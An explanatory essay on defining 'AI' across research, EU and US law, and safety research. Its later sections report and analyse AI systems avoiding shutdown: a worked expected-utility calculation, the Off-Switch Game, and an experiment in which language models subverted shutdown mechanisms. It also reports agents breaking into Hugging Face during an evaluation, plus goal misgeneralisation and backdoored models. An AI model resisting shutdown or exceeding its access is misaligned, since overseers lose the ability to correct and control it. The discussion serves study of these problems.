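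Müller's distinction removes many apparent contradictions, but it does not determine which methods belong to the set. In 1968, members of the team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a procedure for finding the shortest route, and they became well-known AI researchers. For each place it might check next, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance that remains, and it checks the place with the lowest total first. If the estimate is zero everywhere, A* does the same as a procedure Edsger Dijkstra had devised earlier without any connection to AI. As Haigh concludes, whether people classed such work as AI could depend more on affiliation and branding than on any relation to thought.

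The programmer Simon Willison defended the ordinary use of "AI" in "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He had felt some pressure to say "large language models" instead, but decided that this made him harder to understand and that correcting other people's vocabulary took time better spent discussing what the systems do. He added that the name has been in use since 1955, and that people who want to talk about the machines of science fiction can say "artificial general intelligence".

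This is good advice for most conversations, but it doesn't fully answer Lipton, because a word can be easy to understand and still raise false expectations. Ordinary usage also changes quickly. Haigh reports that when someone at his university mentions artificial intelligence, they almost certainly mean systems that generate text or images. A few years earlier, Wooldridge wrote that internet chatbots with canned replies were not AI.

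### Four test cases

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to particular systems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its designers had mostly set by hand. AlphaGo combined search with learned networks. The last example is a language model that writes a proof and passes it to a theorem prover to check.

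The third case is an ordinary credit-scoring regression. Suppose a bank estimates the probability p that a borrower will default from

log(p/(1 − p)) = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (debt divided by yearly income).

A borrower with two missed payments and debts equal to 40 per cent of her income scores −3 + 1.6 + 0.6 = −0.8, which makes p about 0.31. The bank fits the three numbers to past borrowers by maximum likelihood, the same principle developers use to fit a language model to text.

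| What "AI" or its substitute covers | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | Credit regression | Language model with prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic methods only, as in the 1970s | Yes | Its search only | No | The prover only |
| Machines with human-level intelligence | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Any of the field's methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, if regression counts as machine learning | Yes |
| "Applied statistics" | No | Its networks only | Yes | The model only |
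| SALAMI | Yes, if choosing a move is an inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems that generate text or images | No | No | No | Yes |

IBM's website for the 1997 match denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. IBM had good commercial reasons to avoid the name, which was out of favour at the time, but the denial was wrong by the definitions in the textbooks of the day. Deep Blue also counts against treating learning as essential to AI, since that would exclude the machine that many people think of first.

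The regression is hard to classify for the opposite reason. If AI includes everything fitted to data, it includes a formula with three numbers that a clerk could work out on paper. If AI excludes the regression, the boundary has to depend on something other than the use of data or maximum likelihood, such as the number of parameters or the range of tasks. Both are matters of degree, so any cutoff is partly a matter of convenience. Lawmakers still have to choose one, but scientists can call the model a regression without deciding whether it is AI.

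AlphaGo and the model with the prover each combine a learned part with a part that searches or checks, so no single description of method fits either system. "Applied statistics" covers only the learned part, and the older use of "AI" for symbolic systems leaves that part out. Calling the whole system AI includes both, but a user who relies on the model with the prover still needs to know that the prover checks only the proof, not the model's translation of her question into logic.

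## How laws define AI

Lawmakers and AI researchers started with different ideas of what AI is. P. M. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and analysed policy documents for "Defining AI in Policy versus Practice" (2020). The researchers tended to prefer definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents more often compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that comparisons with humans fit hypothetical future machines better than those already in use, so policy based on such comparisons could neglect present harms. For example, a definition based on human likeness could leave out a credit regression that leads a bank to refuse someone a loan.

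### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, avoided the comparison with humans when it proposed an AI Act in April 2021. According to a Council working paper on the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), an AI system was software that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, and that its developers had built with a technique listed in Annex I. That annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

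- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including deductive engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The EU's proposed definition of AI covered machine-learning systems, explicit reasoning systems, and much software that people had not thought of as AI. In *The EU wants to regulate statistics*, Christofides objected to including ordinary statistical methods. Deloitte reports that critics found the definition too broad and that the European Parliament then tried to narrow it.

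The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system without listing techniques. Under Article 3(1), on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, an AI system runs on a machine, works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings.

Most of these conditions exclude very little under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". A program that waits for a person to type in its inputs is autonomous enough, provided nobody specifies the output exactly. The Act says only that a system "may" adapt, so a network with frozen weights isn't excluded. A system's objective can be implicit, meaning that an observer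 could deduce it from the system's behaviour.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes two kinds of technique that make inference possible: machine learning, and approaches based on logic and knowledge that work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation" (*Recital 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The recital also requires more than "basic data processing" and excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people.

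The Commission's list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques repeats the second entry of the 2021 annex almost word for word and adds search and optimisation from the third. The Commission therefore again lists all the techniques of 2021 except statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, now as examples of what "infers" means.

The Commission interprets "infers how" as referring mainly to the phase in which developers build the system. The trained delivery robot therefore qualifies as AI because a learning algorithm derived its network from data, whatever the finished network does at the fork. The Commission also cites an international technical standard under which a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data. A court could apply the Commission's test without deciding whether the robot has a reason for taking route B, a question philosophers of inference dispute.

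### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission approved the draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner".

The Commission places four groups of systems outside the legal definition of AI. The first group improves or speeds up established methods of mathematical optimisation. Examples include a weather simulation in which a learned model approximates the behaviour of clouds, and a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The second is basic data processing, such as a database query for last month's customers or a dashboard that displays average sales by region. The third is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions when an exact one would take too long.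 The fourth is simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Under these exclusions, a system's method alone does not determine whether it legally counts as AI. The satellite network uses machine learning but falls outside the definition. The Commission concedes that simple predictors may technically count as machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance. A developer therefore has to know how much a system does as well as how it works.

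### Four systems and the EU test

To apply the test, one can ask whether the system works out its output without a person specifying it, whether it uses the kind of technique Recital 12 describes, and whether the guidelines still exclude it.

| System | Works out its own output? | Technique in Recital 12? | Excluded by the guidelines? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert system with hand-written rules | Yes, a diagnosis | Yes, logic and knowledge | No. Early systems of this kind are one of the Commission's examples of AI. | Yes |
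| Linear regression | Yes, a prediction | Yes, read literally, since it learns from data | Apparently, among the optimisation methods | Probably not |
| Chess program with search and a hand-made evaluation | Yes, a move | Yes, if search is enough | Yes, as a classical heuristic | No |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Yes, text | Yes, machine learning | No | Yes |

The expert system counts as AI despite the recital's exclusion of rules defined solely by people. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules, but the program combined them to reach a conclusion about a patient whom no programmer had considered. The Commission calls this applying encoded knowledge to new situations. A program that only displays a warning when a patient's temperature exceeds 38 degrees is executing an instruction. Many programs fall between these two, and the guidelines set no number of rules, or of steps linking them,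 at which execution becomes inference. They also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from expert systems that do count as AI.

A linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum. For example, it might estimate a delivery time as 14 minutes plus 3 minutes for each door on the route, with both figures fitted to past trips. This fits the Commission's own description of supervised learning. Yet its guidelines exclude from the definition of AI systems that improve optimisation or "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regressions themselves are excluded, or only programs that speed up such calculations. The Commission's reason, that these models do not go beyond basic data processing, favours the first reading, but its examples are all about saving computation,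 which fits the second.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, check data and keep technical documentation. Whether a bank that assesses applicants with its own regression model has these duties may therefore depend on whether the model counts as an AI system, even though the bank would refuse the same applicants for the same reasons either way.

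The exclusion of the chess program is harder to reconcile with the Commission's own list of AI techniques, which includes search. The program uses minimax, a search procedure that assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If one move allows replies scored at +3 and −5, and another allows replies scored at +1 and 0, the program plays the second because its worst result is better. The Commission puts this program among the classical heuristics, noting that it needs no prior learning from data, but the expert system, which the Commission counts as AI, needs none either. By this standard, the expert system MYCIN was an AI system, but the chess computer Deep Blue probably was not.

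Language models clearly fit the legal definition of AI, whether or not they reason. The Commission gives models that learn to predict the next word fragment as an example of machine learning, and lists generated text as a type of output.

### The charge of vagueness

The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, attributes the difficulty with the Act's definition to two competing aims. Legislators wanted a definition flexible enough for future technology, but companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. The word "infers" in the definition serves the first aim better than the second.

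In its guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, the European Commission says that it cannot list every system the definition covers and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Each system has to be assessed on its own architecture and functions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to update the guidelines as new questions arise. It also notes that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any requirements under the Act, which concentrates on a limited number of risky uses.

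That last point removes most of the practical worry about dashboards and chess programs. It helps banks and hospitals little, because they often use regressions and hand-written rules for risky purposes. The guidelines do treat many years of established use as one sign that a system is only basic data processing. But a method's age doesn't show how much harm it can do. Medical expert systems, for example, date from the 1970s.

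### The 2026 amendments and the OECD

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing this definition. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revises Article 3 only by redefining "safety component" and adding two categories of smaller company. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, which gives a bank more time to determine whether its regression model meets the definition. For AI in certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

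The amendments confirm that explicit reasoners can be AI systems. A new annex lists codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, and one code covers symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, and systems based on search and optimisation. The code would make little sense if none of these systems counted as AI, though it doesn't make every search program an AI system. The amended Act also distinguishes between methods in its data requirements. Developers who train a high-risk system must meet quality standards for their training, validation and test data, while those who build one without training must meet them only for test data.

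Much of the EU's wording matches the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as revised in November 2023. The OECD's earlier definition, like the EU's 2021 proposal, referred to human-defined objectives. The revised one allows implicit objectives. The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

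The OECD and the EU interpret "infers" differently. For the OECD, a system infers when it computes an output from an input using one or more models and algorithms. An image-recognition network does this when it labels a picture, and so does a regression when it scores a borrower. The OECD's definition imposes no duties by itself, so its breadth causes few problems. The EU attached duties to almost the same words and then needed guidelines to exclude ordinary statistics.

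### Laws that count computing operations

Laws on the most powerful models select them in another way, mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. For each parameter and fragment, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 400 billion parameters it needs 3.6 × 10²⁵. (The estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every fragment, which many large models do not.)

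The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

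California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" in almost the same words as the OECD, with no restriction on technique, but the law's duties depend on narrower terms. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither model in the example would reach that figure, since a model trained on the same amount of text would need more than 1.1 trillion parameters.

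A developer's duties also depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators chose these definitions to target a select group developing the most advanced models.

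New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered certain cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same compute threshold and the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

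Before training begins, developers can estimate compute much more easily than a model's abilities. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

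A threshold based on training compute can only cover learned systems. A theorem prover that nobody trained would have zero training compute, even if it ran for a year in the world's largest data centre. California's broad definition of "artificial intelligence model" would arguably include the prover, but its developer would have no duties as a frontier developer. If the developer attached the prover to a language model, only the language model's training would count towards the threshold. The EU's power to designate models by their capabilities is less closely tied to training, but it applies only to general-purpose models, all of which are currently learned systems.

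## Whether safety research should separate machine learning from AI

Some safety researchers study only machine learning, while others study rational agents however they are built. The first group draws the same boundary as a law that counts training compute, which applies only to learned systems. Whether this boundary helps depends on what causes the failures both groups want to prevent. Some failures happen because a system pursues a goal, some because it learned its behaviour from data, and some can happen in any software.

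### A robot with a reason to avoid its off switch

Suppose finishing a delivery is worth 10 to the robot and a shutdown on the way is worth 0. The caretaker switches the robot off on 30 per cent of its trips, but the robot can prevent this by detouring around his office, which reduces the trip's value by 1. A trip is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average without the detour and 10 − 1 = 9 with it. A robot that maximises expected utility takes the detour, and it would do so for any reduction below 3.

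The calculation is the same for a hand-written planner and a trained network, provided the network maximises expected utility, and it doesn't depend on what the robot is delivering. But a network that never encountered the caretaker in training, and cannot infer what his switch does, has no reason to make the detour. If the convergent rationality thesis is true, fewer networks will be that limited as they become more capable.

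*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traced the problem to how the robot models the person at the switch. In the calculation above, the caretaker acts at random. In the paper, the robot aims to do what is best for a person, is unsure what that is, and treats her decision as evidence. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and she knows which. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it announces the plan and waits, she stops it only when the plan is bad, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, with an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

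This result depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 12q, which falls below 4 once q exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that if the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even when she is perfectly rational.

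Another approach is to reward the robot for being shut down. If a shutdown is also worth 10, a trip is worth 10 without the detour and 9 with it, so the robot no longer avoids the caretaker. But it could then get the same 10 by switching itself off before it leaves. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nate Soares and others studied such designs in 2015 and could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

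All these remedies change the agent's goals or beliefs, so in theory they apply to both planners and networks. In practice, a programmer can write uncertainty about the goal into a planner, but a network's developers have to train for it and then check whether the training worked.

Some language models already behave as though they had made the first calculation. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism when a task was incomplete. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behavior, so the experiment does not establish that the models compared expected utilities.

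A goal can also cause harm because of what it omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its objective gives the vase no value. A planner with the same objective would do this too. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suspect a connection with the frame problem, an old difficulty in logic-based AI about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged without an endless list. Penalising any difference between the room's present and original states would save the vase, but the robot would then also try to stop other people from moving things.

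### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

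Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes this from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the system takes. If the system is optimising some reward, the path has probability p_agt(τ), averaged over the possible rewards. If it is following some rule that optimises nothing, the path has probability p_dev(τ), averaged over the possible rules. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if the system earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. Like Dennett's intentional stance, this test attributes a goal to a system when the goal explains its behaviour well. The result depends on which rewards and rules the researcher considers.

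A success rate alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent with the same kind of training did not seek out the randomly placed coin but still got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The cause is the same as with the sixteen door rules that fit the same four examples. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward cannot favour either, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it acquires. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*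 (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment does not distinguish between two goals that diverge elsewhere, training in it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

Systems that only classify things make similar mistakes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) reports Thomas Dietterich's account of a program in his laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. People had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the program was going by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

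More varied training can reduce the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels reduced it greatly. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent learned to fetch coins anywhere if the coin's position had varied within the last fifth of the level. Variation helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, but the network kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

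Developers can vary a misleading feature only if they know about it or a tool finds it for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that searches for such features automatically. Suppose reaching the cheese scores 1 point, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. A network that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so training that accepts any average within 0.02 of the best possible may stop there. If people then use the network where only 10 per cent of mazes have cheese in the corner, its average falls to 0.1.

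Their alternative trains the network against an adversary that picks the mazes where the network's regret is greatest. A network that ignores the cheese has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps picking those mazes until the network learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the network within 0.02 of the best result against a perfect adversary, the network will score within 0.02 of the maximum on any mix of the mazes. The proof assumes developers can generate the revealing mazes and reward the network correctly in them. In their experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but sometimes failed to prevent it.

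Language models show milder forms of the problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gopher, a DeepMind model, had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression. It still asked a question when no values were missing. An unnecessary question is harmless, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many later actions in a long task before anyone detects it. One remedy is to reward a model for each correct step as well as for the final answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where people can check each step. It does not show that rewarding steps detects an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

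*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the wrong goal also gives an agent the same reason to avoid its off switch. A robot whose goal is to reach the wall instead of the coin will reach the wall less often if somebody switches the robot off.

### Faults that any software can have

A wrong figure, a stolen password or a malicious user can cause harm even when the software involved doesn't learn or have goals. The old statistic behind Michael Jordan's ultrasound result would have been just as misleading in a printed table. But learning can make such faults harder to find. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a face-recognition system that an attacker has trained to open the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A dishonest programmer could hide the same trick in ordinary code, but a colleague who read the code might notice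 it.

| Problem | Explicit planner | Learned predictor | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains by preventing a shutdown | Yes, if it models the switch and nothing offsets the gain. | Not from learning to predict alone. | Possibly, if training rewarded finished tasks and it can find out what the switch does. |
| Its objective leaves out something people value | Yes. It knocks over the vase. | Yes. It may treat a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. | Yes, and training can reward it for finding loopholes. |
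| It learned a substitute that fitted the training data | No, though a programmer can write the wrong rule. | Yes, as with the bubbles. | Yes, as with the coin. |
| People cannot read the cause of an error | Seldom, though a long search is hard to follow. | Usually. | Usually. |
| Somebody misuses it or enters a wrong figure | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |

A learned agent can have every problem in the table. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, an incident that the testing organisation METR described in an August report. The break-in raised the question of whether researchers can still study learning and the pursuit of goals separately.

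### A theory for agents of any construction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to keep its theory independent of the method used to build an AI system. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out to understand problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". They argue that testing will not be enough. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search procedure was meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A more capable system could surprise its designers in much worse ways, so they would need to know why it should work outside the tests.

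Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate what such knowledge would look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because one move does not follow necessarily from another the way the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description defines what practical programs approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent description of intelligent action in general.

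One obstacle is that the standard theory separates the agent from its environment. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 version, the agent receives bits one at a time and tries to predict the next, and the environment may be any computer program. A real machine is part of the world it predicts, so it has to consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody had a good account of which worlds those are. Another obstacle is specifying the agent's goal. If agents are scored by the rewards they observe, an agent that seizes control of its own sensors gets a high score. To reward an agent for producing diamonds, one would have to identify diamonds in whatever model of physics the agent comes to use.

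The theory's best feature is its generality. The switch-off calculation, for example, takes two lines of arithmetic and applies to every maximiser, including those that nobody has built yet. But it doesn't determine whether a particular network is a maximiser. A network with fixed weights also fails the criterion for logical induction, which came out of this programme. The chess example supports both sides. Shannon's tree explains what makes a move good, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero can choose strong moves without a separate search. People learned this by playing against it, which was safe because a lost game does no damage.

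In 2016 MIRI began a second research programme, focused on machine learning. *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI 2016) described the existing work as agnostic about whether future systems would resemble present ones. The new programme asked what would happen if methods like those of 2016 produced general intelligence. Three MIRI researchers planned to spend most of their time on this question for at least a year. In July 2016 MIRI named its older programme "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two.

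Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the new agenda, used "ML system" for programs that learn by methods like those of the time, and "AI system" for programs of any type, usually much more capable ones. They required that a solution keep working as the system improves, so it must not depend on the system failing to discover something. For example, a weak program that learns a video game from its score has to play well to score highly. A better one may discover a glitch that gives unlimited points and stop playing the game its programmers cared about. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled the machine-learning programme when two of its main researchers left.

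### Research on the systems people have

Amodei and colleagues started from machine learning as people practised it. They wanted to prevent accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour the designers did not intend. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) also called for grounding concerns in real machine-learning research.

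"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as an example. If its designers chose the wrong objective, the robot may break a vase to save time, or cover a mess with something it can't see through. If the right objective is impractical to check often, the robot may throw away a phone it should have kept, since nobody can ask the whole office about every object. Even if the objective is right, the robot may do harm while it learns, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or may apply habits it learned in the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

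This approach produces testable problems, and the CoinRun experiments are a good example of what it can achieve. But limiting the research to machine learning does not fit the problems very well. A planner that doesn't use machine learning would also break the vase if it had the wrong objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects that classifying them by technical design does not adequately address.

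Hendrycks and colleagues give a better reason for treating learned systems separately. People cannot read a network's weights, or divide the network into parts and check them one at a time, as they can with an ordinary program. Developers train and test a network on individual cases, so they cannot be sure what they have missed. They also usually cannot fix an error with a short correction, as a programmer can. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not solve the new problems that software created, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect software methods to fail similarly for machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also notes that software safety engineering assumes people have explicitly programmed the control structure.

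Their argument is strong, but it supports a separate set of tools more than a separate list of dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the work into robustness (coping with attacks and unusual events), monitoring (finding hazards), alignment (giving systems suitable goals) and systemic safety (reducing risks in how people use and protect the systems). All four would also make sense for a planner, but the methods would differ. A person can check a planner's goal by reading it, while checking a network's goal may require testing it in many new mazes.

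The two traditions were also closer than their names suggest. MIRI's machine-learning agenda includes inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of getting a program to detect when its training examples do not settle a new case and to ask a person. The insect classifier would have to detect that its training examples never included the same insect with bubbles of a different size. Amodei and colleagues list nearly the same problem under the name "robustness to distributional shift", and Taylor and colleagues say the underlying technical challenge is the same.

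### Learning without acting

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought both traditions could benefit from separating advanced AI from the idea of a rational agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence usually assume a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation, design and programming, each performing a known task.

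Drexler separates learning, competence and agency. A child can learn any language before it can speak one, and a translation program with fixed weights can translate without learning anything new. Neither ability requires a lasting goal. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said that a technology base is not itself an agent and that agents are among the products people can make with it. His slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), apply this distinction to self-improvement. They describe many separate systems that automate the research that produces better systems, in a process people can keep managing, whereas the usual picture is of an agent that improves itself.

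Drexler is right that a more powerful learning algorithm need not produce a system that pursues its own goals. The table gives this some support, since learning to predict does not by itself give a system anything to gain from preventing a shutdown. Developers of a translation service that can only return translations also have a much smaller range of behaviour to check than developers of a general assistant.

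Keeping the services apart is difficult. Drexler had expected specialised systems, but he later acknowledged that language models show how one general technology can provide many services. The same model may translate a letter in one conversation and repair a server in another, often with only its instructions and available tools changed. Developers also train models on long tasks because customers want finished work. Designers can still choose the separation Drexler describes, but competition may push them away from it.

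### Changing how people build the systems

Other researchers want to replace the methods that create the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Such a system needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. It also needs a verifier, which either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

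The delivery robot's specification might be that it never blocks the fire exit. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, the chance of blocking the exit is at most one in a million on each trip. Over 10,000 trips, the chance that the robot ever blocks the exit is then at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1 per cent. The robot's route could still come from a network that nobody understands, because the proof only has to cover what the robot can do.

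The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so the 1 per cent figure no longer applies if the caretaker starts stacking boxes by the exit and the model leaves him out. The proposal requires a model of every future effect relevant to the specification, with cautious overestimates where possible, but not a complete model of the world. That seems feasible for a fire exit and much harder for a rule such as "do no serious harm", which a chatbot could break in many ways. Soares called for formal understanding in 2014, but has since written that he doubts people will be able to prove much about the most important systems. He adds that pushing for proofs was never central to MIRI's plans.

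In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose removing agency from AI. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system could help researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely their proposed actions are to cause harm.

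If the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above one in a thousand, an agent can still take 10,000 actions just below that limit and cause harm about ten times on average. The limit would have to fall as the number of actions grew, and the estimates would have to remain accurate at very low probabilities. The guardrail is a learned system, so it might rely on something that merely correlates with harm, just as the insect classifier relied on bubbles. Someone could also ask the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, connect its answer to a tool and repeat the process, which would make the question-answering system part of an agent.

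The proposal still has some value despite these objections. A system without goals of its own has no reason to hide a dangerous plan, so its errors may be easier to find than those of an agent that gains by concealing them. But someone has to show that training can produce such a system and make it capable enough that people will want to use it, and developers are already selling agents.

### What to call the work

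Disputes about what a field should study are often also disputes about its name. David Krueger wrote in 2026 that people worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their subject respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes, and he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The broader meaning caught on, so some of them began to say "AI existential safety" for the narrower one, while others preferred "alignment". Krueger reports that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for extinction risk again, although it also covers much else. He adds that some people have switched to "AI security" because "safety" had become politically contentious.

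The sociologist Alondra Nelson gives a different history in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), saying that the work always had a broad definition and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names. Nelson and Krueger may both be right about their own communities, which had long worked separately. Yudkowsky's advice is sensible for choosing research projects, but the two problems can share a cause. A lending model that uses postcode as a substitute for reliability fails in much the same way as the network that ran past the coin.

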